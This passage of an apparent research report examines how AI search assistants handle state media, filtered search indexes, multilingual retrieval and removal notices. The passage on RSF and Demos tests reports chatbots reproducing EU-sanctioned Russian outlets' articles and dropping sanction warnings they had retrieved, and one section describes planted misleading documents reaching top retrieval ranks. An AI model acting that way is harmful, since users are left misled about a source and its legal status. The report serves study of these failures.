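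Al Jazeera's independence from the Qatari state is disputed. The network says Qatar provides part of its funding but does not control it. State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* cites outside estimates that over 90% of its funding comes from the state, but nobody can check them because the network does not publish its accounts. The chairman and the director general both belong to Qatar's ruling family. NewsGuard (2024) described the English-language site as state-funded and scored it 52 out of 100.

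State Media Monitor also credits Al Jazeera, especially its English service, with strong field reporting that has annoyed many governments. Al Jazeera's coverage is most constrained on Qatar's own affairs and foreign policy interests. A label would therefore be more useful on an answer about Qatar's role in the Gaza negotiations, one of the subjects FDD asked about, than on one about a South American election, but a single fixed label would be the same on both.

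How an audit labels outlets can change its main finding. With the shared index, 31% to 33% of each model's citations went to outlets that foreign governments fund, such as BBC Persian, Radio Farda, Deutsche Welle and Al Jazeera. Gazzetta concludes that the variety in AI answers about Iran depends heavily on governments opposed to Tehran. But BBC Persian's 686 citations made up at least 14% of all citations on the shared index. If the researchers had counted it as independent, as FDD would, the foreign-funded share would have been 19% at most.

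Labels can also go out of date. The list of foreign-funded outlets includes the Persian service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) classified Voice of America's parent agency as independent until 2024 and as state-controlled from 2025. The profile bases the 2026 classification on reports that government-appointed managers intervened in Voice of America's coverage. According to one report from January 2026, an executive urged editors of the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Donald Trump. A provenance record should therefore store an outlet's status when it published the article as well as its current status.

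### Whether models can judge sources themselves

A model that could recognise state media would reduce the need for lists. FDD gave several models the list of outlets from its study and asked them to pick out the state-aligned ones. Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns, and WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency. It also added Cuba's Prensa Latina, which was not on the list. FDD published no error rates, and some of its other examples depend on its broad definition of "state-aligned", but missing Press TV was an obvious mistake.

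Models sometimes do better when examining a particular claim. When researchers in NPR's test asked how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied which sources models favour when two disagree. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. They first measured how likely each model was to choose each fact, then added a source to each and measured the change. If a model chose a fact 50% of the time without a source and 60% when a government agency supplied it, the source's effect was 10 percentage points.

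The models generally gave the most weight to information from governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This ranking is reasonable for a person's date of birth, which a civil registry would have on record, but it could be dangerous for the number of people police killed at a protest. The researchers used invented agencies with neutral names and didn't test whether the models would give less weight to a state-controlled outlet if a label identified it as one. If an assistant only marks a page "government" for the model to read, the model might give the page more weight.

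Repeating a less credible source's information could make models choose it over a more credible one. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2%. A record of where each page originated could also help, because a system could use it to count 12 reprints of one state agency report as a single source.

Asking a model which sources it trusts doesn't reliably show which ones it will use. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between facts. Swapping the source names on news stories also noticeably changed which stories models selected.

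### Credible sources and supported claims

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) examines how deployed assistants use good and bad sources. The researchers took 100 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, on subjects such as health and the war in Ukraine, and put each to four assistants in six ways. Half the prompts presented the user as wanting to check the claim, and half as believing it. They rated the cited websites, mainly with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, then used a language model to test whether the cited pages supported each factual statement in the answers.

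| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Rated sources that were not credible | Statements with support in any cited page | Statements with support in a credible page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Sources with mixed ratings make up the rest of the first two columns. The assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, and roughly three quarters of these were linked to Russian propaganda outlets. GPT-4o was the most sensitive to the user's beliefs. Of the sources it cited, 2.7% were non-credible for believers and 1.8% for fact-checkers.

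Small differences between the last two columns may not mean much. For Qwen's health answers, 80.8% of statements had support in a credible page but only 77.3% had support in any page, which is impossible if both figures cover the same statements and judgements. The researchers ran the two checks separately, so the language model may have classified the same statement differently each time.

Qwen seldom cited bad sources, but when it did, about 60% of the statements in the answer depended on them. That figure probably comes from very few answers, because the average across all of Qwen's answers was 1%, and about ten such answers out of 600 would produce that average.

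The ratings are a bigger problem for political questions. Vykopal and colleagues counted government websites as credible and excluded unrated websites when calculating credibility rates. An assistant that relied on an authoritarian government's websites could therefore score very well, and citing small, unrated local newspapers would not affect its score.

### Ranking pages by reliability

Experiments with automatic down-ranking have the same weakness. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each page's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

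score = similarity × reliability weight

The weights, chosen by hand, are 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news and 0.35 for unknown sources. A government page with a similarity of 0.80 therefore scores 0.72 and outranks a newspaper report with a similarity of 0.90, which scores 0.675. The weights suit the experiment's subject, health information, but on a question about political prisoners they would push the government's account to the top.

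The experiment used 120 documents and ten questions. Weighting raised the average number of relevant documents in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6. It did much less to keep out ten misleading documents planted by the researchers, which took 16 of the 50 top-five places without weighting and 14 with it. For two questions, more planted documents reached the top five with weighting than without it. Planted documents with false labels were even harder to keep out, so a system can't rely on websites to describe their own reliability.

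*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) proposes learning the weights from user feedback instead, rewarding sources that contribute to correct answers. This avoids a fixed preference for governments. But in a country where most people get their news from the state, users may mark accurate independent reports as wrong.

### When the cited page does not contain the claim

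Even a correct label on a link can mislead if the claim came from somewhere else. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending American searches and split Google's AI summaries into 98,020 claims. They used a language model to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages, and it found that 11.0% lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

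The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers could not read cited social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could save the pages. For politics, 6.4% of claims lacked support, but Google produced only 162 political summaries.

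Choosing better sources would not solve this problem, since Xu and colleagues found that source quality and support for the claims were largely independent. Users can't easily find the missing source by repeating the search either, because on average 29.8% of the websites a summary cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes combine several pages and run related searches in the background. A useful provenance record would therefore include those searches and the pages the model read but did not cite.

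In one example FDD found, ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled "more than 50%" of Gaza, but the two pages it linked to gave figures of 70% and about 81%. A reader who saw a state-media label on those links might conclude that the 50% figure was propaganda, when it had probably come from another page or from ChatGPT's training.

### Pages the search never returned

In the example with 20 pages, a filter removed seven of the eight critical pages. Suppose the 12 uncritical pages all came from state outlets. With accurate labels, an assistant could rank those pages lower and always read the one remaining critical page, instead of finding it 38% of the time. But it would still be missing the seven pages that the filter removed.

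If the filter had removed all eight, down-ranking would not bring up anything better. The labels could at least warn the user that every source belonged to the state. But if the remaining pages came from private newspapers that avoided the subject, each record could be complete and accurate without showing that anything was missing.

A provenance record can describe only the pages that a search returned, so it leaves out any that were removed. The name of the search index may be the most useful field for finding those missing pages, because an auditor can then send the same query to a different index and compare the results. Gazzetta asks AI companies to disclose the index name with every answer, and says this disclosure would have prevented the errors in its own first reports.

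## Searching across languages and indexes

To find pages that its first search missed, an assistant can search in another language or send the question to a second index.

The easiest way to search across languages is for the model to translate its query, for example into English, and then search as usual. But a literal translation keeps any loaded terms in the question, such as "special military operation".

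An assistant can also search once in each relevant language, such as Russian, Ukrainian and English for a question about Crimea, and pool the results. Or it can send the query to several indexes, an approach called federated search. *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* (2025) adds a router that picks which sources to search for each question. Routing saves time, but a router trained on everyday questions might learn to skip a small exile archive that matters only for a few political questions.

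Pooled results can still lack variety, because rerankers tend to favour English and the question's language. *All Languages Matter* found that the most useful pages were spread across several languages. A system can counteract this bias by reserving some of the results, for instance two out of five, for pages in other languages or with opposing views.

### Disputed territories in 49 languages

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested multilingual search on a political subject. Its benchmark, BordIRlines, has 720 queries in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. For Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco claims, the model is asked in Spanish, Arabic and English which country it belongs to. The model has to choose one claimant and can't reply that the territory is disputed.

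For each query, a retriever selected the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages from articles about the territory and its claimants. In all, it returned 7,436 different passages from 905 articles. The researchers mainly compared the answers the model gave from training alone, with passages in the question's language, and with passages in English and all the claimants' languages.

They measured factuality by how often the English answer matched a reference answer, and consistency by how often answers to the same question in different languages agreed. Their measure of geopolitical bias was:

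bias = 100 × (C − N) ÷ N

C is how often the model gives the reference answer when asked in the language of the country that controls the territory. N is the same rate for the other claimants' languages. In one set of results without retrieval, Cohere's Command-R model had a C of 80% and an N of 61%, so its bias was 100 × (80 − 61)/61, or about 31.

Averaged over ten runs, Command-R's bias fell from 28.7 without retrieval to 12.2 with passages in the question's language and 5.9 with passages in all relevant languages. Its consistency rose from 64.2 to 74.3 and then 78.7. But retrieving passages only in the question's language lowered GPT-4o's consistency from 79.9 to 77.2, and GPT-4o-mini's from 78.6 to 71.7. Retrieval can therefore make answers differ more across languages if each answer relies on pages in its own language.

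The researchers also published a fuller table of bias scores, which differ slightly from the ten-run averages.

| Model | No retrieval | Question's language | English only | All relevant languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 31.2 | 12.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.5 | 4.6 | 13.0 |

Searching all relevant languages reduced bias for every model tested, but it was clearly the best option only for Command-R and GPT-4o. For GPT-4o-mini, searching in the question's language worked about as well, and Llama did best when searching only in English.

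When the researchers gave Llama passages only in languages other than the question's, its bias changed direction, to −9.0, so the passages were evidently influencing its answers. But the language of the question can also change a model's answer when the passage stays the same. Given the same neutral English passage for each question about the Spratly Islands, GPT-4o chose Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and China when asked in simplified Chinese.

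Even in the multilingual condition, 93.9% of the passages GPT-4o received for English questions were in English, so an English speaker would hardly have benefited from the other languages.

### Replacing Wikipedia with state media

BordIRlines is an easy test of pooling because Wikipedia's editors in every language are supposed to write neutrally. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), including several of the BordIRlines researchers, ran a harder version in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They collected 118 million articles from state media, including independent public broadcasters, and used these in place of Wikipedia. The model read articles either from the outlets of the country associated with the question's language or from a pool covering all the claimants.

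Pooling made every model's answers more consistent and less biased, but it also produced the lowest factuality scores. Retrieval from Wikipedia raised factuality in seven of eight settings, while retrieval from state media lowered it in eight of 16 and raised it in two.

The reference answers come from Wikipedia, so a lower score partly means that the model's answers matched Wikipedia less often. Still, the result suggests that claims from several governments are no substitute for independent reporting. An assistant that reads Russian and Ukrainian state media can report what each government says about Crimea, but it may still lack an independent account of events there.

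### Newer models and the DELTA method

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and the Llama models in these tests all date from 2024, even in the 2026 study. Newer models may use foreign pages better, but many still answer differently in different languages. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The balance between Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning responses varied by language in broadly similar ways across all three. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 15 of 17 models were inconsistent between Chinese and English on Taiwan's sovereignty, though GPT-5.2 got a perfect score in both.

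Researchers have tested newer models with multilingual search on ordinary factual questions. Park and colleagues argued that retrievers favour pages in the question's language, and they used this finding to design a method called DELTA. It combines a question and its English translation in a single query, then adds the subject's title in both languages, other names for it and a hint about the region. If the subject seems local, DELTA repeats the original wording up to three times to give it more weight in the search. Otherwise, it repeats the English.

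The table gives average accuracy over seven languages: Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, German, Korean and Thai.

| Model | Original question | English translation | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 48.6 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 58.0 |

DELTA beat plain translation by three to four points on average, but it didn't always help. With Qwen, the original German and Spanish questions scored about a point higher than DELTA, and for English questions DELTA lowered accuracy from 70.1 to 63.9, probably because it added repetition but no information.

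The scoring may exaggerate the gains. As in Park and Lee's experiment, it compares short strings of characters, so adding English to a query could raise the score only by changing how the model writes a name. The questions also come from a benchmark whose labelled answers are mostly on English Wikipedia. DELTA's results are good evidence for keeping the original wording alongside a translation, but they don't show that the method would find a censored report.

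Adding pages in more languages does not reliably improve answers. Qi and Chen (2026) warn in *CroSearch-R1* that placing pages from several languages side by side may not help, because the pages can differ too much. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an evaluation in which 13 teams built systems to write reports from multilingual news. Citation accuracy was close to solved, but the reports still missed facts they should have included, and the organisers called for more work on retrieving diverse information.

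### The 20-page example with a second index

In the example with 20 pages, a filter removed seven of the eight critical pages. An assistant that read five of the remaining 13 at random found no critical page 61.5% of the time. Suppose it also reads five pages from an independent, unfiltered index that holds all 20. Those five have a 5.1% chance of including no critical page, so the chance of finding none in either index is 0.615 × 0.051, or 3.1%.

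This improvement depends on the second index being different. If it has lost the same seven pages, the chance is 0.615², or 37.9%. That is worse than the 23.1% from reading ten different pages from the first index, because the second search may return pages the assistant has already read. If both engines also rank pages identically, the second search adds nothing.

The improvement also shrinks if the pages from the second index are in another language and the model ignores some of them. The table assumes that the model has a 50% chance of ignoring each of these pages, independently of the others.

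| Second search | No critical page used |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5% |
| Unfiltered index | 3.1% |
| Index missing four of the eight critical pages | 11.2% |
| Index with the same filter | 37.9% |
| Unfiltered index, half of its pages ignored | 19.2% |
| Index with the same filter, half of its pages ignored | 49.7% |

Two search brands can share one index, as the "tank man" gap on Bing and DuckDuckGo showed, and separate indexes such as Baidu's and Sogou's can filter many of the same names. Switching AI models may not help if both search the same index. An index run by a different company under a different government is a better choice, though it will have its own gaps.

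How often real models ignore foreign pages depends on what the local pages contain. *Where's Waldo?* tested whether models could find a fact that appeared only in the non-English article of a pair. The larger commercial models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three small open models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when asked in English.

When the two articles contradicted each other, changing the question's language shifted the share of answers matching a given article by an average of 55.7 percentage points. In a version where the English article contained the original fact, GPT-5.5 gave that fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language.

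The 3.1% figure is therefore most realistic when the local pages omit a fact rather than deny it.

Extra training cut the difference in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 63.0 points to 1.5. But the researchers trained it to give the original fact, so they had to know which version was right. For a disputed news event, an assistant would do better to report the contradiction. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) attempts this for Chinese and English by extracting an answer from each page separately and grouping the answers before writing a reply. It did much better than asking a model once, but a simple set of rules got all 300 of the same examples right, so the test was too easy to show how the method would handle real news.

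### Replacing one slant with another

A common objection to searching in English is that it replaces a local slant with an American or British one. BordIRlines partly supports this. GPT-4o's answers were most consistent across languages when it was given only English passages, scoring 90.1 compared with 85.2 for passages in all relevant languages. But its geopolitical bias was also higher with only English passages, at 10.9 compared with 2.4. Giving everyone the same pages makes answers more alike, but not necessarily fairer.

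English pages can also come from the government whose slant the search is meant to avoid. In the experiment by Li, Haider and colleagues, answers diverged most when the model read a country's English-language state media, which exists largely to persuade foreigners. With those articles, the bias score exceeded 100 for Llama and Command-R. The researchers couldn't tell whether the English articles were more one-sided or the models followed English text more readily.

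They also found that outlets under government control supplied 39% of the state media pages in a large English web collection in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The most recent part of this rise came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. State media of all kinds made up only about 0.2% of the collection, so these figures don't show that propaganda dominates the English web, but an assistant still can't assume that an English page is independent.

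The best reply to the objection is to search in English as well as the local language. Where a government controls nearly all the local press, even a slanted foreign page can show that an event is disputed.

### Keeping local evidence

Foreign pages can also crowd out better local ones. Reporters in a town know more about its council than an international agency does. Chatbots were less accurate on Hindi news partly because they failed to find the right Hindi pages. *CORAL* (2026) warns that a pooled multilingual collection can return pages on the right subject but from the wrong culture. For example, a question about tenants' rights in Seoul might return another country's law.

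Sometimes the answer exists only in local sources. In several languages, about a fifth of the questions that Park and colleagues linked to a particular region had their labelled page only in the local Wikipedia. The share ranged from 7% for Chinese to 25% for Russian, but the percentages are round, so they are probably based on few questions.

This is a reason to reserve places for local pages as well as foreign ones. The division could depend on the question. A local page is usually the best evidence for a bus timetable or a court's opening hours, but foreign or exile sources matter more when the question is about the government's conduct.

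### Reserved places and false balance

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested reserved places on 210 controversial questions. They first added accurate but one-sided documents to the collection, which made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on each topic. All four models' answers shifted towards the side these documents supported. Fact-checking would not have helped, because the documents were accurate.

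The researchers then used a classifier to label each retrieved page as supporting, opposing or neutral. They gave the model two supporting pages, two opposing pages and one neutral page, and instructed it to avoid bias. Answers scored +1 if they supported the proposition, 0 if they were neutral and −1 if they opposed it. The method moved the average score between 0.106 and 0.350 points closer to zero. This change is the combined effect of the mix of pages and the instruction. An average near zero can also hide one-sided answers that cancel out.

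Reserving places doesn't recover pages that a filter removed. In the 20-page example, the second place for criticism would stay empty unless the assistant searched elsewhere.

Equal places can also mislead. If 5% of pages deny a well-documented massacre, the two-two-one rule gives the denials 40% of the places, and a reader might conclude that experts are divided. Some chatbots already create a similar false balance by presenting pro-Kremlin websites as one side of "conflicting reports".

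The objection is much stronger for questions of fact than for questions of value. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive policy issues, such as abortion and gun control. When an answer gave each side one short paragraph, the two sides' approval rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. Approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that took the participant's side.

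The researchers deliberately left out factual disputes. They asked whether people favoured carbon taxes, for instance, but not whether the climate was changing. Approval doesn't measure accuracy, and Americans may differ from people who live under censorship. But the study supports giving each side space when people disagree about what a government should do.

When asked what happened, an assistant can reserve places in the search without giving each page equal weight in the answer. If a page denies a massacre, the assistant would compare the denial with photographs, witness accounts and independent investigations, and report it as a denial if the evidence contradicts it. This depends on the model's ability to weigh evidence, which is unreliable when the denial is in the same language as the question.

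### What extra searching costs

Each additional search takes time and gives the model more text to process, which costs money. Developers often pay for the search itself too. The measured delays are small for methods that change only the query. With Qwen, Park and colleagues recorded 1.13 seconds per question for DELTA, 1.17 for English translation and 1.38 for the original question. These times may cover only writing the answer, not preparing the query. Translating and rewriting every retrieved page took 3.80 seconds.

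Reserving places also takes little time once a search has returned enough pages. Yang and colleagues found that classifying 20 pages took about 1.5% of the time a model needed to write its answer, or 16% without a graphics processor. A second index requires another request, but the assistant can send both requests at once, so the user waits only for the slower one.

An assistant can lower its chance of missing all criticism without reading more pages. In the example, that chance is 61.5% if all five pages come from the filtered index and 26.7% if two of them come from the unfiltered one.

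The assistant could also search the second index only when the first five pages all agree on a contested subject. In the example, this keeps the chance of missing all criticism at 3.1%, because the second search matters only when the first has found none. The assistant would need the extra search 61.5% of the time with the filtered index but only 5.1% of the time with an unfiltered one, so most of the extra searches would happen where criticism is most likely to be missing.

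## Telling users what was searched and what was removed

An assistant that can't recover a missing page can still warn the user that something may be missing. The table lists four disclosures that would help and who has the information for each.

| What the user learns | Who has the information | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The search engine removed results because of a law | The search engine | Look for the missing pages elsewhere |
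| Which index and market the assistant searched | The assistant's provider | Repeat the search on another index |
| Whether the assistant searched at all | The assistant's provider | Ask it to search |
| Who controls a cited outlet | Whoever keeps an ownership database | Treat its claims as a government's |

One disclosure can't replace another. A censorship researcher would recognize "Bing, China market" as a sign of possible filtering, but most people wouldn't. The third disclosure is the easiest to provide, because the software already records every search. Yet Gazzetta found that companies mostly leave it out, so a Persian speaker who has turned on web search can't assume that an answer came from the web. If the answer has no links, the assistant may not have searched, but the user can't be sure.

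### Removal notices in search engines

Search engines have told users about removed results for 20 years. When Google opened a filtered search engine for China in January 2006, it told users on affected results pages that it had left out some results because of local laws, regulations and policies. It didn't tell them which pages were missing or which law applied. Baidu and Bing have shown similar notices.

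Google tried a more specific warning in May 2012, two years after it stopped filtering its Chinese results and moved the service to Hong Kong. If someone in mainland China typed a word likely to break their connection, Google highlighted the word and suggested changing it. Google dropped the feature by the end of the year.

A notice is useful only if it appears when results are missing and not otherwise. Citizen Lab could not rely on Baidu's or Bing's notices to detect censorship, and Microsoft said in 2014 that Bing had shown one to the wrong users. Google made one of its European notices vague on purpose. People who search for almost any private person's name see a notice that some results may have been removed under data protection law, whether or not any were. This protects people who have had a page removed, but searchers can't tell from the notice whether anything is missing.

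Lumen, a database of removal demands at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, gives much more detail. It began in the early 2000s as Chilling Effects, and in 2002 Google started sending it copies of demands, after the Church of Scientology complained about a critic's website. A results page can link to the demand, which usually shows who wanted a page removed and why. But companies choose what to send, and Lumen can't show secret orders or a search engine's own list of forbidden words.

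Lumen holds a March 2022 letter from the European Commission about the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Engadget's *EU tells Google to delist Russian state media websites from search* reports that Google itself uploaded the letter. The Commission argued that search engines lead people to pages they would never otherwise find, so continuing to list the two outlets would help spread their content.

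### How an assistant can lose the notice

A removal notice is a line of text on a page designed for people, but assistants usually get their results through a separate service for developers. Anthropic's search tool, for example, gives the model each page's title, address, age and text. Google's tool for Gemini returns the queries, the links and a record of which link supports which sentence. Neither format has a field for a removal notice, so the notice probably never reaches the model.

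Even if a search service included the notice, the next step could discard it. A program that keeps only passages relevant to a question about a protest would likely drop a sentence about local law. The model could also leave the notice out of its answer, since the user asked about the protest and not the search.

A user might still see a notice by opening the link that Google or Microsoft supplies to repeat the search, but it would apply to the user's own location.

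None of the audits described so far tested whether an assistant passes on a removal notice. The closest evidence comes from Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, which asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. The Insider reports that in tests in June and August 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised the outlets' articles with links and word-for-word excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Vibe, from the French company Mistral, and Gemini resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused.

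Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that the chatbots sometimes produced these summaries after reading web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. A chatbot can therefore leave out a legal warning that it has retrieved. RSF named the outlets in its requests, though, so its testers knew whose news they were reading.

Users had no such clue in a test by the British think tank Demos, which Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The researchers asked five models, in English, German and French, about 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

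About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims, and 16.6% endorsed the group's material or presented it as a legitimate part of the debate. The other 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. These rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because every question came from the group's own articles. Demos also used models meant for developers. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model in question, GPT-4.1 mini, and that this model had never been the same product as ChatGPT.

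### EU sanctions as a regional filter

The EU's ban on RT and similar outlets is also filtering, because it removes pages under a rule. Both the ban and Chinese censorship are lawful where they apply, but the EU publishes the regulation, names the outlets and lets them challenge the decision in court. RT's French branch did so and lost in July 2022. Baidu's rule about Putin's arrest warrant was not public, and researchers had to infer it from empty results.

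The EU's rule is less clear about chatbots. The European Commission's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) interprets "broadcast" as distributing any type of content by any means, including online. It lists search engines, caching services, social media and hosting companies as examples of businesses that must comply. The list doesn't include chatbots, but it is open-ended.

A recent judgment makes it more likely that the ban covers chatbots. The case concerned three people in Germany who showed RT videos on a free website funded by donations. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today* (2026), the ban applies to anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available, however briefly and whether or not they earn money from it. A company whose chatbot reproduces an RT article seems to fit that description.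 But the case was not about chatbots, and the Commission did not mention them when it updated its guidance two weeks after the judgment, although Maristany de las Casas had asked it in October 2025 to explain how the sanctions apply to them.

If the ban applies, labelling an RT link as sanctioned would not make it legal to show the article. However, the Commission allows media to use extracts objectively to show readers what a banned outlet is claiming, and a company whose assistant quotes a sentence from RT to rebut it might argue that the assistant is doing the same. Labels are a simpler remedy for state outlets that are not under sanctions, such as Xinhua.

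Companies can also fail to apply a published rule accurately. The EU names the outlets it sanctions but keeps no definitive list of their web addresses. Ukrainska Pravda's *Sanctioned Russian media still accessible in EU* (2025), from a Ukrainian newspaper unconnected with the Pravda network, describes how ISD tested 58 addresses belonging to 26 outlets through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers failed to block the addresses in 76% of tests.

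Filters can also remove too much. TechNadu's *EU Sanctions Prompt Google to Deindex Over 200 Websites* reports that Google removed more than 200 sites from its results after a decision by Lithuania's broadcasting regulator. Some of those sites carried legitimate material as well as banned channels. The EU's 20th sanctions package extended the ban to sites that mirror the banned outlets, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A similar ban in Iran would cover Iran International's mirror site.

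The European filter may not apply to an assistant's searches even when the user is in Europe. If the provider sends the search from an American server without a European market setting, the index may return RT articles to someone in Paris. This could explain some of the results that RSF and ISD found, but neither could see where the searches ran.

If an assistant leaves out a banned outlet, it should say so. If someone in Paris asks what RT reported about a battle, the assistant could explain that EU sanctions prevent the service from reproducing RT's coverage, then report what other outlets say about the battle. Dropping RT silently would also comply with the ban, but it would leave the user with the same kind of unexplained gap that a secret filter produces.

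### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million.

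The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) says OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. The company will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public security and fundamental rights. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) also lists independent audits, transparency reports and data access for researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because the law covers risks to media pluralism.

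It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers page retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission did not appear to separate the two, and that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. On Stan's reading, if ChatGPT answers a political question from training alone, the answer could fall outside the new duties, although the user may not be able to tell that ChatGPT did not search.

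None of these duties specifically requires ChatGPT to tell users which index it searched or what had been removed from it. The law does require hosting companies to explain a removal to the person who posted the material, but not to people looking for it. Researchers may benefit sooner than users, because from January approved researchers can request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. An obvious request would be a record of which index and market served each European search. RSF wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is meeting its obligations, and to open proceedings against the other chatbots.

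### What Chinese rules allow an assistant to disclose

China's interim rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, forbid services to produce content that undermines state power or national unity. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee asked developers to maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a set of test questions that the model should refuse at least 95% of the time, but did not ask them to publish either one.

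Chinese authorities seem to accept a general notice that some results were removed, since Baidu has shown one for years. But a company that told users exactly which topic an official had ordered it to suppress could be taking a risk similar to the one the journalist Shi Tao took. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison for sending abroad a propaganda instruction about the Tiananmen anniversary. The court treated the instruction as a state secret.

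Chinese chatbots often indicate that they are withholding something without saying why. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that when RSF asked three of them about Liu Xiaobo, they replied that they could not answer for the time being and added, "Let's change the subject." Such a refusal is still more informative than a fluent answer based only on approved pages, because the user learns that the subject is off limits. In most countries, a foreign assistant that searches a Chinese index would not be bound by the same rules, so it could tell users that it searched that index even if the index's operator could not disclose its filter.

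### Whether people notice labels and believe them

Critics of notices argue that people will either ignore them or come to distrust everything. Researchers haven't tested removal notices in AI answers, but experiments on social media labels partly support both worries.

In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (2020), Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross tested labels like those YouTube puts on government-funded channels. People watched an RT video containing false claims about elections, with or without a label identifying RT's connection to the Russian state. The label reduced the video's influence only if it was prominent enough for viewers to notice.

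Labels may also affect how far state media spreads. Twitter removed its "state-affiliated" labels in April 2023, and NewsGuard found that engagement with the English-language accounts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media rose by 70% over the following 90 days. But Twitter had also stopped limiting how often it recommended those accounts, so removing the labels may have caused little of the rise.

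The wording of a warning also matters. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Katherine Clayton and colleagues showed Americans false headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Without a tag, 29% of people rated them as accurate, compared with 19% when they were tagged "Disputed" and 16% when they were tagged "Rated false". A general warning about misleading articles, shown before the headlines, made people less likely to believe true headlines too. This supports the worry about distrust, but mainly for warnings that don't identify a specific item and what is wrong with it.

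Specific labels have another drawback. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, also from 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones more believable. In one experiment, people were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none had a warning. When some did, people were willing to share 16.1% of the marked headlines and 36.2% of the unmarked false ones.

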